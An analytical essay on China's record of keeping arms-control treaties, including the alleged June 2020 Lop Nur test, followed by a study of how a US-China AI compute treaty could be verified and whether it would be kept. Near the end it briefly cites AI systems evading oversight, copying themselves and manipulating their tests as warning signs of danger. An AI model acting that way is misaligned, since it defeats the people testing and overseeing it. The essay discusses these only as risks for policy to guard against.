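Whether China keeps a treaty depends mostly on what its leaders want. Western governments could restore sanctions on Iran and bomb its enrichment plants, but they can hardly do either to China, which has a Security Council veto and nuclear weapons.

In the 1960s China rejected arms control. It denounced the 1963 test ban and the NPT as ways of preserving American and Soviet superiority, and it exploded its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. It began joining treaties 20 years later.

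| Treaty | China's position | Checks inside China |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Joined in 1984 | None |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty** | Joined in 1992 | IAEA safeguards at civilian sites that China offers |
| **Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)** | Signed in 1996, never ratified | Monitoring stations, but no inspections until the treaty is in force |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | Joined in 1997 | OPCW inspections of declared sites and industry |

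Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms, which began in 1978, gave China a reason to change its mind, because it wanted foreign technology, including nuclear reactors. It also cared more about its reputation after the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. In 1991 France decided to join the NPT, which would have left China the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers outside the treaty.

Most of these treaties required China to give up little. The NPT let it keep its nuclear weapons, and the BWC has no inspectors. The test ban was a greater sacrifice. China had carried out only 45 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis by the German research institute SWP. A ban therefore left China with much less data than they had for designing new warheads. The political scientist Alastair Iain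 Johnston has argued that China signed largely because it did not want to look like the country that had wrecked the treaty.

China signed the test ban under Jiang Zemin, whom Way and Weeks do not class as a personalist ruler. Xi Jinping has far more personal power than Jiang had, so China's decisions in the 1990s may be a poor guide to what it would do now.

### What inspectors can see

China's voluntary safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1989, and the agency inspects sites including a Russian-supplied centrifuge plant. These inspections show little about China's weapons programme. China also used to report its stock of civilian plutonium to the agency every year, but stopped after its report for 2016, while it was building reactors that could produce plutonium well suited to weapons.

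Inspectors see more in China under the Chemical Weapons Convention. China declared former production plants but no stockpile. Its large chemical industry is subject to routine inspections by the OPCW, which has carried out several hundred inspections in China. Some of these check Japan's compliance rather than China's, because Japan must destroy the chemical shells its army left there in 1945.

The test-ban treaty assigns China 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory, and by early 2018 five stations had met the required standard. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* describes a 2020 US complaint that China had blocked access to its seismic sensors. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, confirmed that data from the five stations had stopped in 2018 but said transmission had resumed in August 2019. The treaty is not in force, so China had no binding duty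 to send the data.

### Pakistan's bomb and missiles

The best-documented charge against China is that it helped Pakistan develop nuclear weapons. According to A. Q. Khan, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in the early 1980s. China denies this, but in 2004 inspectors in Libya found a bomb design with Chinese text, which Khan's network had sold to Gaddafi. Even if Khan's account is true, China broke no treaty, because it did not join the NPT until 1992.

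In 1994 and 1995, however, a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, which hold centrifuge rotors in place, to Pakistan's enrichment laboratory. By then the NPT forbade China to help Pakistan make a bomb. The United States considered sanctions but accepted that senior Chinese leaders might not have known of the sale. In May 1996 China promised not to assist any nuclear facility that lacked safeguards. A year later it promised not to start new nuclear projects with Iran, and in 1998 the United States let a long-delayed nuclear trade agreement with China take effect.

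No treaty bans selling missiles, but in the early 1990s China promised to follow a Western-led supplier group's guidelines restricting exports of missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km. American intelligence concluded that China then shipped M-11 missiles to Pakistan, and the United States imposed sanctions in 1993. China argued that the guidelines did not cover the M-11. It made a more detailed promise in November 2000, but the United States was still imposing sanctions on Chinese firms in 2023 and 2024 for supplying Pakistan's missile programme.

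China seems to have kept its promise not to help nuclear facilities without safeguards better than it kept its promises about missiles. The nuclear promise was less open to interpretation, and China received something in return for it. But outsiders know only about the transfers that were discovered, and Pakistan may have needed less nuclear help once its own plants were working.

### The past biological programme

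The State Department believes that China carried out offensive biological weapons work until 1987, three years after it joined the BWC, and never fully disclosed it. According to The Washington Times (2022), the department made this charge in its compliance report and complained that Chinese officials had refused for a second year to meet Americans about it. The department repeated the charge in its 2025 report and added that the Chinese military had continued research in 2024 on toxins with possible military uses, according to The Washington Times (2025).

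China says it never had an offensive biological weapons programme. There is much less public evidence than for the Soviet Union, because no Chinese equivalent of the Soviet defectors Pasechnik and Alibek has described the work in public and no foreign team has visited the laboratories. Research on toxins is also legal if its purpose is defensive.

### The alleged nuclear test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosions, one of them on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden them by decoupling, which is setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its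 obligations under the test ban. In 2019 the State Department had reported only "concerns". Its report of April 2025, almost five years after the alleged explosion, did not mention Chinese explosive tests, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

Robert Floyd, head of the test-ban organisation, responded the same day in a statement from the CTBTO (2026), saying that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. He added that the network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb.

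On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the time as 9:18 GMT and the magnitude as 2.75. In a second CTBTO statement (2026), Floyd then confirmed that the network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart, but said they were far too weak for the CTBTO to determine their cause. His two statements are compatible because the first covered only events that looked like a nuclear test. But Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd had not mentioned the two events earlier.

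Yeaw later told diplomats that the signals, recorded at a station in Kazakhstan, indicated a single explosion and did not look like mining, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, also found the signal, which had strong compression waves relative to shear waves, as explosions often do. Small earthquakes can look the same when only one good station records them, so NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

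Seismologists are also unsure where the events happened. SWP places them beneath the Lop Nur test site in western China, while Osugi notes that the coordinates Floyd gave are well over 100 km from the site. SWP suggests that an explosion caused the first signal and the collapse of the resulting cavity caused the second. But the coordinates for the two events are about 60 km apart, and if they were accurate, the events could not have involved the same cavity. Because only one station provided useful data, the coordinates may be wrong by 60 km or more.

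The size of the alleged explosion depends on whether it was decoupled:

actual yield = apparent yield × decoupling factor

The State Department puts the apparent yield at 10 tonnes, and NORSAR puts it at 3 to 15. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies study, according to which a cavity in hard rock, like the granite at Lop Nur, reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. The actual yield would then be 200 to 400 tonnes on the State Department's figure, and 60 to 600 on NORSAR's. SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes is strong evidence of a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. The argument is circular, because the estimate of 200 to 400 tonnes already assumes that somebody set off a device in a cavity.

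### What later analysis found

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, has since searched the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June for events that routine processing missed. The search compared the recordings with the signals of 76 known earthquakes and explosions in the region. A weak signal that resembles a known one probably came from near the same place, so this method can find much smaller events than routine processing can. It produced 30 detections, most of them in working hours and in places with a history of such activity, which suggests mining and other industry.

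This neither clears China nor supports the accusation. Ivan Kitov knew the date from news reports but not the time, and no analyst had reviewed the 30 automatic detections. The method can also miss an explosion that is not close to any of the known events.

Satellite images are also inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. China dug tunnels and built stores for explosives at the site between 2020 and 2024, but SWP points out that similar work is visible at the American and Russian sites. Nobody has announced finding radioactive particles or gas from an explosion, which would be much stronger evidence. The United States may have secret intelligence, but Yeaw declined to say whether it does, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

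China calls the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing (Zhou, 2026, *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations*). President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary later said this would not include nuclear explosions. China has done little to remove the suspicion. Yeaw said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its test site in Nevada, and SWP reports that China, like Russia, declined an American invitation to visit Nevada.

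The charge is plausible but unproven. China has a motive, because it has conducted few tests and so has less confidence in new designs, and a test of this size could have escaped identification. But the public evidence is a single weak signal whose location is uncertain.

### What a very small explosion would hide

The CTBT sets no minimum size for the explosions it bans. The United States and the other four recognised nuclear powers read it as banning any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, explains that even "hydronuclear" experiments, which release very little nuclear energy, would break the ban. No seismic network can detect all such experiments.

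Seismologists can detect smaller explosions where they have recordings of earlier tests for comparison. Liang quotes a 2020 study suggesting that at known test sites the international network might detect underground explosions of a few tonnes or less. Decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large cavity to muffle it, makes detection harder but is difficult to do. Kitov estimates that hiding a kiloton would require a cavity about 20 m in radius. The volume needed grows roughly in proportion to the yield, so 200 to 400 tonnes would require a radius of about 12 to 15 m. The builders would have to remove thousands of cubic metres of rock unnoticed, and radioactive gas might still leak through cracks. They also could not be sure in advance how well the cavity would muffle the explosion.

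According to the National Academies study, explosions below 100 tonnes would help a state check the safety of its weapons and develop simple low-yield ones. Explosions between 100 tonnes and a kiloton would also let it work on better ways to compress a bomb's core. Small secret tests could improve China's arsenal, but a test of a full-sized hydrogen bomb would be far too large to hide.

If the CTBT were in force, the United States could demand an explanation or ask for an inspection near the epicentre. It is not in force because nine of the 44 countries whose ratification it needs, including China and the United States, have not ratified it. A signatory still has a general legal duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose, so a secret test would have been a serious breach of faith, but not a violation of a treaty in force. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball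 proposes voluntary checks at the test sites in the meantime. These would need the consent of the governments under suspicion, and they could not show what happened in 2020.

### An arsenal without limits or inspectors

No treaty has ever limited the number of China's nuclear weapons or let foreigners inspect them. China is estimated to have about 600 warheads, and Russia and the United States around 4,000 each (Japan Today (2026)). Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* gives more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States, probably because it includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

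China's ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, said in February 2026 that it was "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible" to expect China to join three-way talks with the United States and Russia while its arsenal was so much smaller. The gap makes a bargain difficult. A freeze on all three arsenals would leave China at a permanent disadvantage of six or seven to one. If all three countries instead accepted New START's old limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, China could legally more than double its arsenal.

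Secrecy also protects a small arsenal more than a large one. A country with a few hundred warheads has to worry that an enemy could destroy most of them in a surprise attack, and inspectors would learn where they were. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, which gives China a reason to refuse inspection even if it would keep to a limit. The argument gets weaker as the arsenal grows, and it does not apply to every kind of limit. In 2021 researchers found some 300 new missile silos in northern and western China on commercial satellite photographs. A cap on silos, like the one in SALT I, would therefore not need inspectors, but it would leave the number of warheads inside them unknown.

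The United States answers that China's arsenal is growing too fast to leave out. DiNanno complained that it had "no limits, no transparency, no declarations, and no controls", according to Space War. Secretary of State Marco Rubio put it at just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2026, and the United States expects over 1,000 by 2030. SWP cites a projection of 1,500 by 2035. Yeaw said that China might reach parity with the United States in four or five years. That is hard to reconcile with the US projection for 2030, since the United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile.

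This growth does not break the NPT's rules on who may have nuclear weapons, but it is hard to reconcile with the treaty's duty to negotiate towards disarmament. China files national reports under the NPT. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China submitted one to the 2026 review conference, in a format that the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states agreed in 2013. The format does not require a warhead count, and China has never published one.

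On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, for their first three-way summit. In a joint declaration they repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The declaration set no date for the dialogue and did not mention negotiations on reducing weapons, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons (Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*). China has held this position since its first nuclear test, and it does not require China to do anything until the others agree.

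The wording on nuclear war also came from an earlier statement, which the three countries signed with Britain and France in January 2022. TASS published that statement in full, and it reaffirmed the NPT's duty to negotiate on disarmament. China has added several hundred warheads to its arsenal since the start of the decade, and after Shenzhen it still has no limit on them to comply with.

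## What inspectors would have to check under an AI treaty

China has never let foreigners count its nuclear weapons, and under an AI treaty it would have to let them monitor some of its most valuable computers. Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China to work out what that would involve. Each country must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and allow monitoring of it. Failing to declare such a run is a violation. Neither country has to stop developing AI, because the purpose is to warn each of what the other is building. Daley assumes that both want this warning, but concedes that a country that expects a small lead to become permanent would have no reason to sign.

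A training run is the long calculation that produces an AI model. It adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in operations such as single additions or multiplications. Developers connect thousands of advanced chips built for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100, in a data centre, a building with the power and cooling that large numbers of computers need.

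### How large a violation would be

The number of chips that a training run needs is

chips = C ÷ (r × t)

Here C is the total number of operations, r is the number each chip performs per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose they reach 40% of that speed and the run lasts 100 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW.

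| Threshold (operations) | Chips needed | Power | Share of a 1,000 MW data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 MW | 0.3% |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW | 3% |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 MW | 29% |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for checking AI agreements. Four of them would ban training above a stated threshold, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. European Union law already places extra duties on the developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developers report these figures themselves, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says such reporting is no substitute for outside checks.

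With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a violation could take up 3% of a very large data centre's capacity while the other 97% is used for permitted work.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors would start with an inventory of advanced chips, which few companies can make. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential for printing the circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. They would also need access to China's own chip factories. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware governance mechanisms and thinks a chip registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

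The chip registry would resemble nuclear material accountancy, with serial numbers like those on missiles under START I. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects that can be counted, and none should be missing.

Chips already sold would be difficult to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite this count, think investigators could trace most of the others but might still be left with about a million unaccounted for. If those chips are about as fast as an H100, they could do about 35 runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. As with Iraq's missing bombs, the gap would not prove that anyone was hiding anything, since some of the chips may have broken or be sitting unused in a warehouse.

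Inspectors must also check that registered chips stay where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two methods. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras, which governments could start doing immediately. Alternatively, each chip could answer coded messages from servers in known places. No signal travels more than 300 km in a millisecond, so if a server receives the answer within a millisecond of sending its message, the chip is at most 150 km away. Ansari considers a software version of this method nearly ready. But anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies a chip could use it to answer from somewhere else.

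### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites could search for undeclared data centres, much as they once counted missile silos. A site with 10,000 chips usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which stand out on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this one test and that intelligence agencies may do better.

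A site with 29,000 chips would therefore probably be visible unless the state disguised it. But a patient violator could use 9,000 chips, which draw about 9 MW, and finish the same run in about 320 days. Electricity records might reveal such a site, because data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do cold stores and some factories. In China, inspectors would also have to get the records from state-owned companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tries to hide its data centres might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

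Hidden sites were also the main weakness of nuclear safeguards. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under full safeguards, though Iraq started preparing to do so in 1990.

### Inspecting the declared sites

At a declared data centre, inspectors could count the equipment and compare it with the declaration, as American and Soviet teams did with missiles in 1988. Ansari rates this method as ready to use. Inspectors could learn how many chips a site has and how they are connected, but they could not tell what the chips are calculating by looking at them.

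The connections between chips may help inspectors distinguish training from other uses. Chips in a training run constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions can work with much less. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and only a slow link to the outside. Inspectors could check this without reading any code, much as inspectors at Votkinsk used an X-ray device to tell banned missiles from permitted ones without seeing the whole design. But engineers are learning to train models over slow links. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between computers on different continents.

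The two governments would also have to decide who inspects. Parties to two-country treaties have nearly always inspected each other, but Daley's agreement has a jointly run technical secretariat. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 33 treaties and found that inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. For an AI treaty with many members, they propose continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, backed by visits.

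They would also let unusual data trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government would have to make an accusation. This could overcome the reluctance that has left the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections unused, though a system with many false alarms would soon lose support. The system would also be hard to staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

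### Checking what the chips did

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared work is what the operator claims and checking that there was no undeclared work. It describes six layers of verification. Three use equipment: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The layers are largely independent, so a violator would have to defeat several of them.

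*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to check the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. A monitoring device records the time and calculates a short code, called a hash, from all the data that passes. Even a small change in the data would produce a different hash, but the hash does not reveal the data. The operator stores the data and must later show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic.

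Inspectors could then choose some of the declared work at random, as under New START, and run it again in a small computing centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets. No such centre exists yet. Suppose the operators of a data centre with a million chips disguise a run of 10²⁶ operations as permitted work, so that about 3% of its records are false. A random sample of 100 records then has a 95% chance of including at least one false one (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But inspectors must also recognise it as false, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need ways to detect code and data designed to fool such a test.

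Inspectors would also have to account for the time when chips were supposedly idle. Over 100 days, a million chips provide 2.4 billion chip-hours, and the banned run needs about 70 million. If inspectors can explain 95% of the chip-hours, the unexplained 120 million are still more than enough for the banned run. Inspectors at a large plutonium plant have the same problem when measurement error could conceal enough material for a bomb.

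Meters inside the chips could give more exact figures. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters were designed for finding faults and are not tamper-resistant. Ansari cites an estimate that secure chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. He concludes that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

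### Auditors and interviews

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments need not wait for new technology. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could read messages, code and records of computer use, question employees, and use AI to search the files. Inspectors would then learn the purpose of a training run, which they could not learn from a hash or a power meter.

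The commentary compares these auditors to the inspectors who counted Russian and American warheads, but those inspectors saw the warheads only under covers. Auditors who could read a company's code and messages would have access more like UNSCOM's in Iraq, which Saddam accepted after losing a war. The commentary argues that foreign governments can already steal most of these companies' secrets. Even if they can, a government may be unwilling to hand those secrets to a rival, especially if the company also does military work.

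The practical methods of inspection are familiar, but neither the United States nor China has a system for using them, even with its own inspectors. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, American regulation does not include this, and Chinese rules give outside evaluators no continuing role while a company develops a model.

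Interviews and whistleblower programmes also need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective, while Baker and colleagues think their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Iraq's nuclear programme stayed secret despite having thousands of employees, which supports the more cautious view. A hidden training run would probably need far fewer people.

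### Where the likeness to missiles fails

A banned missile is illegal wherever inspectors find it, but the chips used in a violation may be doing permitted work a week later. Daley places large AI data centres somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Satellites can find the buildings but cannot show what the chips inside are calculating.

The amount of compute needed to produce an equally capable model also falls as researchers find better algorithms. Suppose, for illustration, that it halves every year. After a little over three years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵, and 2,900 chips drawing 3 MW could produce it in 100 days. Governments could lower the threshold, but satellites would probably miss a site that small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that a state could develop better algorithms on a secret cluster and then use them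 in larger training runs on monitored chips.

INF inspectors could watch a crew destroy a missile, but a trained model is a file, so a state could delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Daley therefore warns that if inspectors discover a training run only after someone has copied the model, the agreement has provided information but no warning. Inspectors who compared records every three months might discover a 100-day run only as it was ending.

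A model can also become more capable after the main training run. Developers can train it further on particular tasks, or let it calculate for longer before it answers. They can also train a small model on a large model's answers (distillation). Any of these methods may use less compute than the threshold. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for later training. But Daley's agreement would not cover letting a model calculate for longer, because that is not training.

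### Baker's optimism and Daley's warning

In his study of nuclear verification, Baker asked whether the main objections to inspection would be harder to overcome for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, so governments might also agree to disclose the locations of their data centres, even if they would prefer to keep them secret. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less, if the rules covered only very large training runs. The lack of precedents need not rule out inspections either, since the IAEA's safeguards at first covered only research reactors and expanded over several decades.

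Baker calls his conclusion "qualified optimism" because it depends on two kinds of preparation. Engineers must find secure and affordable ways to check chips without revealing secrets, and governments must start early with a limited system that they can easily extend. Ansari's ratings suggest that the engineers had not finished their part three years later.

Daley thinks the difficulties make each other worse. Regular reports on chip use could reveal how often a company runs experiments and how reliable a country's computers are. The other government could store the reports and learn more from them later, with better AI. A country that fears this will provide less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access. Improvements in monitoring can therefore also help spying, and the trade-off between transparency and security may worsen after the treaty is signed.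 Domestic opponents can exploit any remaining doubt, as opponents of a nuclear test ban did when they stressed that a large cavity could muffle an explosion.

Daley mainly proposes designing each check to reveal whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, and letting the inspected country see what inspectors collected and kept. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party prove the result of a calculation without showing the data. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

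Baker's comparison shows that none of the objections is necessarily fatal on its own. But he considers them one at a time, so he does not answer Daley's argument that solving one can make another worse. Joint experiments could show how serious that problem is. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, divide the possible verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based ones. They say the methods vary in maturity and need further testing, and discuss how the United States and China could develop them through research that both trust. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a nuclear test ban before governments agreed on one in 1996, but Daley thinks AI is changing too fast to allow that much time.

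## Whether authoritarian states would keep an AI treaty

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, doubts that any agreement with China could be checked. In a September 2026 Fox News interview quoted in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), he contrasted AI with the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War and said that "in this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify". He added that China had already rejected slowing down.

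Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further and predict that Beijing would sign a treaty and then cheat. They think China would want a treaty because American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China is behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain from slowing the United States while it secretly continued its own development. The National Institute for Public Policy published both their essay and Koch and colleagues' study of violators.

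They also argue that AI is unsuited to treaty limits because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any change in what an inspector could count. They disclose that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument. Existing chip controls already have gaps. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking to use such chips through cloud services.

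Dodge and Hochberg put the chance that a treaty would really limit advanced AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They instead want the United States and its allies to deny China access to chips, chipmaking tools and expertise.

### How well the history supports the sceptics

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to behave as Germany did under the Treaty of Versailles. But Germany was a democracy until 1933, and its courts punished people who exposed its violations of the treaty. The case supports their point that governments often fail to respond to cheating, but counts against their belief that the rule of law makes a country comply.

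Dodge and Hochberg also say that the Soviet Union and Russia had an extremely poor record. That is true of biological weapons, and the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile are further examples. But the Soviet Union destroyed its declared missiles under the INF Treaty, and there is no good public evidence that Russia exceeded New START's warhead limit while inspectors were visiting. Dodge and Hochberg claim that arms control treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons they covered, but the missile treaties let it learn more, and American estimates of Russia's deployed warheads became less exact once inspections stopped.

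China's record doesn't settle whether it would keep an AI treaty, because no treaty has required it to give up something as valuable as advanced AI under foreign inspection. Dodge and Hochberg rely partly on trade agreements, and say China took the benefits of these and used its power to avoid the duties. That is a reason for caution, but World Trade Organization rules do not give foreign inspectors access to Chinese factories.

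Russia has generally kept limits on large weapons that inspectors could count, but has broken bans on things it could hide. It has far fewer advanced chips than the United States or China, so it would give up little by accepting a limit on large training runs. Russia might matter more as a place where another country could hide chips or rent computing power.

Sacks is right that nobody can yet verify a full AI treaty, but that is a weak argument that verification will never work. The United States didn't trust the Soviet Union, yet the two countries agreed to inspect each other's missile sites 24 years after failing to agree on test-ban inspections. Governments may not have that long to agree on how to verify an AI treaty.

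Export controls, the sceptics' alternative, have some of the same problems as a treaty. Any chips that smugglers get past customs officers would also be hard for a treaty's inspectors to find. Export controls don't need China's agreement, but an agreed inventory would let inspectors into Chinese data centres, where American customs officers cannot go.

### A pact without trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts the sceptics' premise but not their conclusion. Wagman argues that the two governments need to agree only on avoiding catastrophe. Neither gains from losing control of an AI system that can copy itself, evade oversight or help someone make a biological weapon.

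She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development they will slow or stop when the signs appear. The signs would include a rapid increase in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and more sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate the tests they are given. Verification could be imperfect as long as cheating was detectable and its drawbacks were large enough to make complying the better choice.

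The American-Soviet missile treaties show that enemies can make such bargains. But those treaties limited things both sides could count, whereas Wagman's warning signs require judgement. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for six years about a radar that was visible from space. Governments would disagree much more easily about whether an AI system had tried to deceive its testers, especially if one country's leading company held the evidence.

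In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start with the terms of a deal rather than with inspections. They argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get one that slows both countries.

This answers part of Dodge and Hochberg's argument. An honest pause would preserve the American lead, so China would have little reason to want one unless it expected to cheat or refusing would be worse. A threat can make refusing worse and also serve as the penalty for cheating. But Iraq shows that pressure loses its effect when the target expects the pressure to continue even after complying. The United States would therefore have to make a credible promise to relax its restrictions if China complied.

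Some Chinese officials and scholars favour cooperation. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing in September 2026 that there was "a growing need" for it. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University wants officials on both sides to put the presidents' understandings into practice, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

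China gives up nothing by making statements like these, and inspectors cannot verify them. The fact that its leaders see AI as a danger to themselves is better evidence that China might want limits. The Associated Press reports that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, warned that month that people with "ulterior motives" could use AI against China's political security. A ruling party that fears losing control has a selfish reason to restrain its own companies, but it might also conclude that it needs stronger AI than anyone else.

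### Why AI may make cheating more tempting

A small lead in AI might bring a much larger advantage than a few extra missiles. In the earlier example, inspectors had to catch 57% of violations to deter cheating when undetected cheating was worth 10. If it is worth 100 and nothing else changes, they have to catch 94%.

Nobody knows whether a lead of a few months would be decisive. It might be if AI systems could disable a rival's weapons, or speed up AI research so much that the leader kept pulling away. It probably would not be if the rival could copy the results within months. A ruler who sees a one-in-ten chance of permanent dominance may still be tempted to cheat, and one who thinks a rival sees that chance may cheat out of fear. The danger of losing control of the AI reduces the temptation, since it makes winning a secret race less valuable.

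A state could also break an AI treaty faster than the other parties could respond. Work on the 9M729 missile and the Krasnoyarsk radar went on for years, but a large training run may take only about 100 days. After the exposure of Natanz, the IAEA's Board took more than three years to report Iran to the Security Council. If an AI treaty used a similar procedure, the finding would come long after the violator had its model.

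### Companies and the party

Companies would have to do most of the complying with an AI treaty, rather than armies or ministries. Chemical weapons inspectors already visit private factories, but a chemical company seldom expects to gain much from a secret nerve-agent plant, whereas an AI company could gain customers and investors from a banned training run. A company might also cheat without its government's knowledge, as a Chinese company may have done when it sold ring magnets to Pakistan. A treaty would therefore need a way to distinguish a government that cheats from one that fails to control a company.

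Dodge and Hochberg assume that the Chinese Communist Party would use its control over Chinese companies to help them cheat, but it could also use that control to enforce a treaty. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start, after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators. A government that can do that can probably shut down a training run faster than an American agency that has to defend its order in court.

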